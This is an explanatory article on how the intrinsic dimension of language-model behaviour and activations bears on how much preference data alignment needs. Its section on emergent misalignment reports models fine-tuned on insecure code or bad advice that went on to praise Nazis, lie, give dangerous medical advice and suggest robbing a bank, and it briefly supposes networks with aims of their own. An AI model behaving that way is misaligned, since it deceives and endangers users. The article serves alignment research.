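# The intrinsic dimension of AI model behaviour and how much preference data oversight needs

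## What would it mean for a model's behaviour to be low-dimensional?

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. This can be much smaller than the ambient dimension, which is how many numbers are used to record each point. For example, a satellite receiver on a train logs latitude, longitude and altitude, but the train cannot leave its track, so its distance along the track from the first station is enough to locate it.

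Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have begun to ask the same question about the behaviour of large language models. These are neural networks that produce text, and the biggest have trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model's tendencies to lie, flatter, help with crimes or resist shutdown could in principle each depend on those parameters in a different way. If the tendencies mostly rise and fall together, developers have far fewer things to get right. Developers correct behaviour partly with human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect, and the number they need depends on how many independent ways the behaviour can vary.

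### Comparisons and reward models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, but this alone does not make it a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about governors, gambling law and the calendar. A model that has had further training, called post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

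Part of post-training relies on comparisons, in which a person, or now often another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A set of these choices is called preference data. Lambert describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Christiano and colleagues developed an early version for simulated agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where a human overseer compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Their stated aim was to satisfy the overseer while asking as few questions as possible.

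The step from choices to scores uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only show differences between scores. To train a reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

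*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each judge perceives that score plus a personal bias for that answer, and picks whichever answer looks higher. The difference between a judge's biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the randomness in the data comes from differences between people.

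Statisticians first used the model to rank competitors, and it still works well for that. Sun and colleagues cite a public "arena" that ranks 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. Reward modelling is a much thinner business. Each answer typically appears in one comparison and never again, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each. The way out is to predict scores from features of the answers. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum,

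r(A) = w₁f₁(A) + w₂f₂(A) + … + w_d f_d(A)

where the f's are measurable features (length, accuracy, politeness) and the w's say how much judges care about each. There are now d weights to learn in place of N scores, and they also apply to answers that nobody has compared. This is where dimension enters the cost of the data. Modern reward models compute their features with a neural network, but the logic is similar.

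A preference can have many dimensions even when it ends up as a single score. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, describes preferences as multidimensional but "squashed into one number". It adds that they drift during labelling and depend on how a question is framed.

Developers use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers, or to provide the score that further training tries to increase. Lambert notes that post-training now uses comparisons alongside example answers and tasks with automatically checkable solutions. Comparisons remain the main tool for qualities that are hard to quantify. According to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, most AI companies try to make their language models safe by training them further on human preferences. Oversight here means supplying the judgements that reward wanted behaviour.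 "Scalable" oversight is the attempt to keep supplying them when the work is too difficult for people to judge efficiently.

### Five meanings of "low-dimensional"

The phrase covers several quantities that have little to do with one another, and one of them is not a dimension.

While a network processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. At any one layer, a million sentences give a million points in a space with several thousand dimensions. The points may all lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and the intrinsic dimension of the activations is the dimension of that surface.

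Behaviour is low-dimensional in the sense of *control* if someone can alter it by changing only a few numbers. A direction is a pattern in the activations or parameters along which some trait rises or falls, and sometimes one direction is enough to turn a well-behaved model into a badly behaved one. The activations may still fill many dimensions even when one direction is enough to change the behaviour.

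Suppose a tester draws up a table with a row for each model and columns for how often it lies, flatters, refuses, and so on. If the columns rise and fall together across models, a few hidden variables, called factors, can account for most of the variation in the table. Psychologists use the same idea to explain why pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others.

*Preferences.* Here the dimension is the number of features that people's judgements depend on, the d in the weighted sum above. It describes the judges rather than the models, so it could be large even if all existing models were very similar.

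*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify something to a reader with stated background knowledge. A ten-character shelf mark is enough to specify a long novel to someone with a library that owns it, but someone without the library needs the full text. Similarly, one number may set how "good" a model is, but only because the network already contains an elaborate notion of goodness for the number to act on.

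Users' preferences about a model's behaviour can have many more dimensions than the developer's control over it or the factors a tester finds in it. Suppose an assistant fills in a questionnaire on a hundred topics, and b₁ to b₁₀₀ record how blunt it is on each. Its developer has a single dial, t, which adds the same amount of bluntness to every answer. A tester who compares versions that differ only in the dial setting will see all hundred scores move in perfect step and will report one factor. Users may like bluntness about tax and hate it about bereavement, so their score for a questionnaire is w₁b₁ + … + w₁₀₀b₁₀₀, where each weight can be positive or negative. Their preference therefore has a hundred dimensions, even though the developer has one dial and the tester finds one factor.

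Comparisons between these versions would not reveal the hundred individual weights. Two versions with dial settings t and t′ differ in score by (t − t′)(w₁ + … + w₁₀₀), so a judge who compares them, however many times, provides information only about the sum of the weights. If the likes and dislikes cancel, the judge is indifferent between all the versions. A developer who later sets the topics separately will have almost no data on what users want.

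Description length is also different from dimension. "Blunt on the first fifty topics, gentle on the rest" is a short description of a point in a hundred-dimensional space, but a pattern set by a hundred coin tosses takes a hundred bits to describe. The network's activations could fill many dimensions, because they also encode the language, subject and length of each question.

### The argument in four premises

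The hope that a modest amount of preference data could secure good behaviour comes down to an argument like this:

1. The behaviours that matter for alignment vary along a small number of factors, k.
2. Comparisons can fix a model's place on each of those factors.
3. The factors stay the same in deployment, where the model meets people and tasks that its training did not contain.
4. Whatever lies outside the factors is harmless.

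If all four hold, the number of comparisons a developer needs grows with k, and the trillions of parameters drop out of the calculation.

The claim about k factors concerns traits such as honesty and willingness to cause harm, so it could be true even if a model's prose style varied in thousands of ways. Comparisons can show where a model falls on a factor only if the data include pairs of answers that differ on that factor and judges can tell which answer is better. The questionnaire data lacked such pairs.

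The premise about deployment addresses a general problem that UK AISI describes. Training data determines behaviour only on the narrow slice of inputs it contains, and infinitely many functions fit that slice but differ elsewhere. Stable factors would rule out many of these functions, because a model that was honest in the tested cases would also be honest in the others. The factors still leave out variation that looked too small to count and behaviour that nobody measured, so the argument needs a separate premise that neither does harm.

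### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the optimism about a small k comes from one surprising result. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small specialised dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with a reply that contained vulnerable code. The users had not asked for vulnerabilities and the replies did not mention them.

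Betley and colleagues then asked the model about other things, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task is called emergent misalignment.

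The effect was partial. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on the eight questions featured in the original study, compared with 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance. The original team had picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour.

Insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause misalignment in the original tests by Betley and colleagues; the purpose given in the request also mattered. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models whose training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues have since found misalignment in models trained on such educational requests when the test prompts contain cues from the training prompts.

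Other groups have reproduced the finding, but not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein saw it in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models they tested showed it consistently across repeated runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models, which also have more than 200 billion parameters. The effect is real, but it seems to occur mostly in large models.

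Training on insecure code also changed seemingly unrelated behaviours, as it would if they shared a factor. If every behaviour had its own independent setting, the training should have changed the code and little else. Wang and colleagues got the same result by training models on bad advice in several other fields. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions to rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme.

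They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a numerical reward for each. These rewards carry far less information than thousands of written examples, but broad misalignment still appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it, so a little information is enough to bring it out.

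### Characters learned from text

In *Thousand-Dimensional Structure*, Africa and Irving (2026) suggest that insecure code and praise for Nazis go together in a network because of the text it trains on. That text comes from many people in many situations, and knowing one thing about a person and their situation helps to predict the rest. For example, someone who writes malicious code may well be malicious in other ways. A network predicts text better if it learns such links, and the training task doesn't specify which traits should be independent.

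Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a general account of AI assistants. They propose that a language model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots from films. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly interact with. To predict how training on a particular answer to a prompt will change the model, one asks what sort of character would give that answer. The training makes the Assistant more like that character, including in ways the training examples didn't cover.

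The reasoning resembles updating on evidence, which can work quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is a decent programmer and not a saboteur. Suppose also that a decent programmer leaves a certain kind of security hole in 2% of tasks and a saboteur in 60%. Each insecure example then divides the odds by 30. They are about 33 to 1 after one example, nearly even after two, and 27 to 1 in favour of the saboteur after three. Real models don't behave this neatly. GPT-4o still gave mostly ordinary answers after 6,000 examples, and Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating fine-tuning as pure updating is somewhat too strong. A bad answer can also have other explanations, such as the character being sarcastic.

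The account does explain some odd results. Marks and colleagues cite one in which models trained to use archaic bird names went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. The account also fits the educational control in the insecure-code experiment, since a character who supplies flawed code on request is being helpful. Wang and colleagues found that the direction that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also activates, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally questionable characters.

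If an assistant's conduct follows from its character, and a moderate number of traits describes that character, then its conduct varies along a moderate number of factors. The persona selection model does not supply that number. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities range from all goal-directed behaviour coming from the character to the underlying network having aims of its own and merely playing the part. Separately, research from the MATS fellowship programme suggests that post-training holds a model to its character only loosely.

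### A thousand dimensions

Africa and Irving, writing for Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligent AI, hope that a structure with "between one and a trillion" dimensions, perhaps about a thousand, can describe how the different aspects of a model's behaviour are coupled. They think nobody understands alignment well enough to specify a trillion separate numbers. If emergent misalignment fully explained how behaviour varies, there would be a single scale from good to evil and developers would only have to get one number right, but they do not believe it does.

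Such a structure would lower the sample complexity of alignment, which is the number of data points needed to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. Developers could then spend more effort on each data point, and the data and the training might not need to be as accurate. The coupling can also help developers. Africa and Irving cite a study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, who mixed a small share of training for traits such as honesty into ordinary post-training. Scores improved on 44 of 53 alignment tests that differed from the training tasks.

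Their longer-range hope comes from developers' current practice of training each generation of models partly on text that earlier models wrote. If this practice preserves character, some point in the thousand-dimensional space might lead, over successive generations, to a superintelligent system that is still aligned. They want to be able to predict that path, but they do not expect the space itself to stay the same, since it reflects how humans differ and a superintelligent model would not be at human level.

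The thousand is a research target that no measurement yet supports. It is a number of factors, in the sense used above, but the findings Africa and Irving cite for it concern several different things. Some concern control, meaning single directions that change behaviour, and one concerns approximate low-rank structure in a table of a model's output scores. A figure in the thousands would at least be workable. Africa and Irving imagine a theory with 2,000 variables, a thousand for the known structure and a thousand for the places bad behaviour might move to, and standard numerical software can solve equations of that size.

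## How is intrinsic dimension estimated?

Intrinsic dimension is a property of the shape that data points come from, and researchers estimate it from a finite sample, such as the activations a network produces on 10,000 prompts. The sample alone does not determine the dimension. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out that one very wiggly curve can pass through every point of any dataset, which would make all data one-dimensional.

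*Lizard Brain*, a paper on the geometry of complex datasets, notes that intrinsic dimension has no agreed mathematical definition. For smooth shapes this matters little, because the usual definitions all give the same number. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, work mainly with the pointwise dimension, which depends on how quickly the data accumulates around a point. Let p(r) be the probability that a new data point falls within distance r of a chosen point x. If r is small, doubling it doubles p(r) on a line, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by eight in a solid. In general p(r) grows like r^d, and the pointwise dimension at x is

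d(x) = limit of log p(r) / log r, as r shrinks to zero

Logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise. With real data, r can never reach zero, because below some distance there are no other points.

### Linear methods

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. It gives a list of variances, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, one for each axis. The simplest estimate of dimension is the number of axes needed to reach some share of the total variance, often 90% or 95%. The participation ratio avoids choosing a threshold:

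PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

It equals 1 if all the variance lies on one axis, and n if the variance is spread equally over n axes.

Suppose the variances along the principal components are 10, 5, 1 and 1. An 80% threshold gives two dimensions, a 90% threshold gives three and a 95% threshold gives four. The participation ratio is 17²/127, or about 2.3. All of these are reasonable summaries of how concentrated the variance is, but if the data lies on a curved surface, none of them is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point.

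A spring with many turns, a radius of 1 cm and a height of 2.45 cm shows the difference. Points along the wire have almost the same variance in all three directions, so the participation ratio is 3. Counting the components needed to explain a set share of the variance also gives 3 for any share above two thirds. But a single number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate a point on it. Methods that use only each point's nearest neighbours give 1, if the sample is dense enough for those neighbours to lie on the same turn.

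One remedy is to run principal component analysis separately on the neighbourhood of each point, where a smooth curve is nearly straight. The estimate then depends heavily on the threshold. Binnie and colleagues tried eight threshold rules at their default settings, with 5,000 points and neighbourhoods of 80. For a one-dimensional helix, two rules gave 1.0 and another gave 3.0. For a 70-dimensional cube, the estimates ranged from 1.0 to 55.2. The estimate also cannot exceed the neighbourhood size, because k neighbours can span at most k directions.

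### Correlation dimension

Grassberger and Procaccia proposed the correlation dimension in 1983 for the study of chaotic systems. It applies the growth rule to pairs of points. Let C(r) be the fraction of all pairs that are less than r apart. If C(r) grows like r^d, two radii are enough to find d:

d = [log C(r₂) − log C(r₁)] / [log r₂ − log r₁]

For example, if 0.2% of pairs are within 1 unit of each other and 1.6% are within 2 units, doubling the radius multiplies the count by eight, so d is 3. The method assumes that the growth rule holds between the two radii. The estimate depends on both the shape and how the data is distributed over it.

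A sample soon runs out of close pairs. N points make about N²/2 pairs. If the data has diameter D and the growth rule holds all the way up to D, the fraction of pairs within r is about (r/D)^d. There must be at least one such pair to count, which means that d cannot be much more than

2 log N / log(D/r)

Eckmann and Ruelle published this limit in 1992. If the smallest usable radius is a tenth of the diameter, the limit is 2 log₁₀ N, where N is the number of points. The largest dimension the method can return is 8 with 10,000 points and 12 with a million. A result of 50 would require 10²⁵ points.

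Binnie and colleagues object that the growth rule generally fails long before r reaches the diameter, so the formula is not a strict ceiling. They found the correlation dimension accurate on data sampled from sets of rotations. Methods of this kind still need a lot of data, and Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, describe their exponential need for points as a fundamental limitation.

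### Nearest-neighbour methods

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator, from 2004, uses the distances from a point x to its k nearest neighbours, T₁(x) to T_k(x). It assumes that the data has constant density out to the k-th neighbour. The nearer neighbours then behave like points dropped at random into a d-dimensional ball of radius T_k, and the chance that any one of them lands within a fraction u of that radius is u^d. When d is large, most land close to the edge, so their distances are nearly equal to T_k. The value of d that makes the observed distances most probable is

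d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ log(T_k(x)/T_j(x)) ]⁻¹, summing over j = 1 to k − 1

The estimate from a single point is noisy. In a slightly corrected version of the formula, the variance is d²/(k − 3), so with k = 20 neighbours and a true dimension of d = 10, the standard deviation is about 2.4. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all points. MacKay and Ghahramani later showed that averaging the reciprocals and inverting the result works better, especially when k is small.

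TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced, uses only the two nearest neighbours. Call their distances r₁ and r₂. The ball that reaches the first neighbour has volume v₁ = ωr₁^d, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The shell between the first neighbour and the second has volume v₂ = ω(r₂^d − r₁^d). If the points are scattered at random with constant density, v₁ and v₂ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, like the waits for two successive buses that arrive at random. For two such draws,

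P(v₂/v₁ > R) = 1/(1 + R)

The density has dropped out, because crowding the points together shrinks both volumes by the same factor. Now write μ for the ratio r₂/r₁. Since v₂/v₁ = μ^d − 1, the ratio μ exceeds a value m exactly when v₂/v₁ exceeds m^d − 1. Putting that in place of R gives

P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

This is a Pareto law with exponent d. The logarithm of a quantity that follows it has an average of 1/d, so the estimate for N points is

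d = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.10, 1.25, 1.05, 1.40 and 1.20. Their logarithms are 0.095, 0.223, 0.049, 0.336 and 0.182, which add up to 0.886, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.886, or about 5.6. The standard error is roughly d/√N, or 2.5 here, so five points are too few for a reliable estimate. With 2,500 points and the same estimate, the standard error would be about 0.1.

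Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to a rearranged form of the Pareto law, which gives the same result in large samples. They tested it on sets of 2,500 points. The estimate was 2.01 for a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions) and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined so that it had no edges. For a 20-dimensional set with many extreme outliers, the estimate was 6.05, because a few points had second neighbours much farther away than their first. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest ratios between these two distances raised that estimate to 22.16 and left the other two almost unchanged.

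Gride, a generalisation of TwoNN that Denti and colleagues published in 2022, compares more distant neighbours, for instance the second with the fourth or the 32nd with the 64th. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, give the distribution of the ratio μ between the distances to neighbours n₂ and n₁:

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [ μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) × B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) ]

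Here B is the beta function, whose value is fixed for given n₁ and n₂. Setting n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 recovers TwoNN. In most other cases, a computer has to search for the d that best fits the ratios. Gride assumes constant density out to the farther neighbour, which is a stronger assumption than TwoNN's, but it lets the user choose the distance at which to examine the data.

### Scale, noise and density

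The choice of distance matters because most real data has different dimensions at different scales. The train's satellite receiver makes errors of a few metres in every direction. On a map of the whole country its readings form a line, but readings taken within a metre of each other fill a three-dimensional blob. An estimator that uses only very close neighbours will therefore give a dimension of about three instead of one.

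Facco and colleagues simulated 50,000 points on a flat sheet, with slight noise added in 20 directions. With random subsets of around 1,000 points, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 2. In larger subsets, neighbouring points were closer together, and the estimate rose as noise came to dominate the distances between them. Facco and colleagues recommend plotting the estimate against subset size and looking for a plateau. Estimates from samples of different sizes may therefore not be comparable, even when the samples come from the same source.

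Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, found no plateau in two collections of handwritten digits. Noise distorts estimates from small neighbourhoods, while bends in the shape and changes in density distort estimates from large ones. Their method therefore sets the neighbourhood size separately for each point, growing the neighbourhood until a statistical test detects a change in density. The test uses the dimension to calculate volumes, so the method starts with the TwoNN estimate, then alternates between choosing neighbourhoods and re-estimating the dimension until both settle.

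On MNIST, a set of 70,000 digit images with 784 pixels each, this lowered the estimate from 15.19 to 13.47. On a smaller set of digits, the estimate fell from 10.43 to 8.05. Nobody knows the true dimension of handwriting, but the method did well on a noisy two-dimensional strip placed in 20 dimensions, estimating its dimension at about 2.35. Di Noia and colleagues warn that an estimate given without its scale can be misleading.

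Noise affected every estimator that Binnie and colleagues tested. On spheres of radius 1, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 substantially changed some estimates when the surrounding space had many more dimensions than the sphere. The correlation dimension was the least affected by noise. A few outliers had little effect on most estimators.

### Data in several pieces

All of this assumes that the data lie on one shape with one dimension. They may instead lie on several separate pieces, called a union of manifolds. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that photographs of different kinds of object lie on pieces of different dimension. The pointwise dimension is still well defined in this case, since it can take a different value on each piece. The Hausdorff dimension, another standard definition, assigns the whole set the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece.

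TwoNN averages the logged ratios, so it averages the reciprocals of the dimensions. If half the points lie on a 2-dimensional piece and half on a 10-dimensional piece, the average is (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.3, and the estimate is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

A rare piece of the data can have almost no effect on the estimate. Suppose that 99% of a model's activations lie on a 5-dimensional piece and the other 1%, from some unusual kind of request, lie on a 100-dimensional piece. Even if both pieces are densely sampled, TwoNN gives 5.05. A low estimate for the whole dataset is therefore weak evidence about uncommon situations. Joshi and colleagues mention a method called Hidalgo that allows for several pieces, although they assume a single piece in their own study of language models.

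### High dimensions

The shortage of close neighbours gets much worse as the dimension rises. Schulte and Rügamer applied TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator to points drawn from solid balls of known dimension, using 20 datasets of 5,000 points for each dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the gap grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove it. With the true dimension fixed at 50, placing the ball in a higher-dimensional space barely changed the estimates.

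By a rough calculation, TwoNN returns about 200 for 5,000 random points in a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 1. Almost all the points lie very near the surface, in directions almost perpendicular to one another, so a typical pair is about 1.41 apart. A typical point's nearest neighbour is about 1.33 away, and its second nearest is only half a per cent farther. The logarithm of the ratio of these two distances averages about 0.0048, whereas an estimate of 1,000 would require an average of 0.001.

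The estimator fails here because the "neighbourhood" is wider than the radius of the ball, so density can't be assumed constant across it. No sample that anyone could collect would fix this, because a ball of half the radius holds only one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume. Even neighbours 0.5 apart would require about 10³⁰⁰ points. If a network's activations did fill a thousand dimensions, these estimators therefore could not show it.

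Researchers often respond by treating their estimates as lower bounds. This is reasonable for balls and cubes, but Binnie and colleagues found that overestimates were common for data sampled from sets of rotations. Noise also raises estimates. Another common defence is that estimates can still be compared if they are all too low. This requires the bias to be consistent, and Schulte and Rügamer prove that it is not consistent across the layers of a network.

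Binnie and colleagues advise using several estimators over a range of settings. Most of the estimators they tested worked well up to about six dimensions and poorly beyond that. A method called ESS, which uses the angles between neighbouring points, did much better on high-dimensional data, but no method was satisfactory on curved shapes with more than six dimensions.

### Factor analysis

Tables of behaviour scores are usually small, with perhaps a few dozen models and ten or twenty tests. That is far too few points for neighbour methods, so researchers turn to factor analysis. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few factors plus something specific to that test:

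score on test j = a_j1 F₁ + a_j2 F₂ + … + a_jk F_k + e_j

The weights a are called loadings. With standardised scores and one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 should have correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. If no single set of loadings can reproduce the correlations among a larger set of tests, the analyst adds a second factor. Principal component analysis counts all the variance in the table, including each test's own noise, whereas factor analysis is meant to explain only the variance the tests share.

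The analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule, from 1960, keeps every principal axis with more than the average variance, which is 1 for standardised scores. But chance alone produces some axes above that average. With 50 models and ten unrelated tests, the largest variance is typically around 1.8, and Kaiser's rule would keep several factors even though the tests have none in common.

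Parallel analysis is a fairer way to decide how many factors to keep. In the version by Buja and Eyuboglu that Binnie and colleagues describe, the analyst shuffles each column of the table separately, which preserves each test's spread of scores but removes any link between tests. The analyst repeats this many times to see how large the factors' variances get by chance, then keeps only the factors whose variances exceed that level.

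Twelve models can still show at most eleven dimensions, however many tests are run, because N points always fit in a flat space of N − 1 dimensions. Shuffling also treats each model as an independent case, so if half the rows are variants of one base model, their shared ancestry can look like a factor. And because factor analysis is linear, it can overcount, as principal component analysis does on the coiled wire. Models that differ in a single setting may appear to have several factors if their scores follow a curve as that setting changes.

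## What do the estimates say about neural networks?

In trained language models, the estimates are far below the width of the layer. For layers that represent each input with 4,096 numbers, the estimates are typically a few dozen dimensions or fewer. They also tend to rise in the early layers and fall in later ones. Both patterns appear across many models, but researchers disagree about what they mean.

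### Image networks

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, studied networks that classify photographs. Each layer turns a picture into one point. They took about 500 pictures from each of the seven largest categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, ran TwoNN on each category separately and averaged the results. In two widely used families of networks, the estimate peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell, forming a curve they called a hunchback.

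The estimates for the last hidden layer were based on about 2,000 pictures from all categories. They ranged from about 12 to 25, in layers 512 to 4,096 numbers wide. Networks with lower estimates were better at classifying new pictures, and the strength of this correlation was 0.94.

The hunchback seems to come from training, since the curve for an untrained network was flat. Ansuini and colleagues also compared TwoNN with linear methods. In the last hidden layer of one network, TwoNN gave an estimate of about 18, whereas principal component analysis needed about 200 axes to account for 90% of the variance. They also generated artificial points with the same variances and correlations as the real activations but no other structure, and TwoNN's estimate for these was about a hundred times higher. The low estimate for the real activations therefore depended on curved structure that variances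 and correlations don't capture.

### Language models reading text

With a language model, the researcher first has to decide what counts as a point, because each layer holds a separate list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a 2023 study, Valeriani and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. They mainly studied existing image and protein models built as transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and took a preliminary look at one language model. Across the layers, they found an early peak in intrinsic dimension, then a valley, and less consistent signs of a second peak.

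Most later studies use only the last token's activations, because only these can draw on the whole prompt and the model uses them to predict the next token. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied these activations in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and layers 4,096 wide. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, ending at arbitrary points, from each of three text collections and applied Gride to batches of 10,000. The estimated intrinsic dimensions were of the order of ten. In four of the models, a peak in the estimates began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

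The peak seems related to understanding the text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the estimates stayed low in every layer. In a model with public training snapshots, the peak grew over time. Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recover facts about a sentence from each layer's activations. Around the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering the sentence's length and better at detecting whether it was grammatical or made sense.

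Valeriani and colleagues had instead placed the processing of meaning in the valley after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes partly from whether the estimates use averaged tokens or the last token. They also found weak evidence that models with higher peaks predict text better (a correlation of −0.46 between peak height and prediction error, p = 0.09). There is therefore no general rule that lower estimates are better, although in image networks a low estimate in the last layer went with good performance.

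Longer sequences give similar results. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied the TwoNN estimator to 100-word sequences from Wikipedia. The estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model, and in some it peaked again near the end. Estimates are also low for small models. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) tested six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the estimates were 1% to 3% of the layer width.

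### Answering questions and reasoning

Joshi and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, measuring at the last token before the model's answer. The estimates mostly fell between 5 and 37, in layers 768 to 4,096 dimensions wide.

Joshi and colleagues' results also depended on where in the layer they measured. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which it passes to the next layer. The output of a layer's final block showed a clear hunchback, while the running total changed more smoothly. They also converted each layer's activations directly into an answer, to see how early the model had reached one. Accuracy often jumped at or just after the peak, a link they describe as correlational.

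Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the estimate in the last layer. But the last-layer estimate was a poor guide to ability. Its correlation with accuracy varied a lot between sets of questions, and disappeared when Joshi and colleagues compared all the models that beat the baseline. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model was narrowing down its options.

The studies above all take one point from each prompt. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues instead took a point at every step while a model wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. Their estimates decreased in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues had found a peak. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) treats each answer, of up to 15,000 tokens, as a separate dataset.

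These results are compatible with the earlier ones because they concern different sets of points. Activations from ten thousand unrelated excerpts vary with the text the model reads, while activations from the steps of one solution vary as the model works, perhaps through a narrow range of ideas. Successive steps also depend on one another, but the estimators assume that the points are drawn independently.

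### The last word of the prompt

Even among studies that use the last token, the choice of text can reverse a result. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 Wikipedia passages that ended in nouns with 10,000 that ended in prepositions. The nouns had higher estimates in nearly every layer, as one might expect from their greater variety of meaning. But the passages contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 different words in each set and 400 passages per word, the prepositions had higher estimates.

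The explanation lies in which points are neighbours. A model's activations for the same word in different contexts usually lie close together, in a cluster. Suppose N passages contain n different final words, each equally often, so that there are N/n passages per word. An estimator that looks as far as the k-th neighbour stays inside the cluster if k is less than N/n. It then measures how the model's representation of one word varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. With a larger k it has to reach other words, and it begins to measure how the vocabulary is arranged. They call this the global regime. The switch begins at

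n = N/k

The two estimates in the first comparison measured different things because k was 128. Each preposition had about 230 passages on average, so its neighbours could all be the same word, but each noun had fewer than four, so nearly all its neighbours had to be other nouns.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula with nouns in eight models, varying the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. The switch came where they predicted for every value of k they tried. Adding nouns lowered the estimates in the local regime and raised them in the global regime.

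Ordinary text mixes the two regimes, so a single estimate for a batch of excerpts blends them. About one word in twenty in English is "the", so in a batch of 10,000 excerpts cut off at random, around 500 end in it. The 64 nearest neighbours of each of these can all be other excerpts ending in "the", while the neighbours of an excerpt that ends in a rare word must mostly end in other words.

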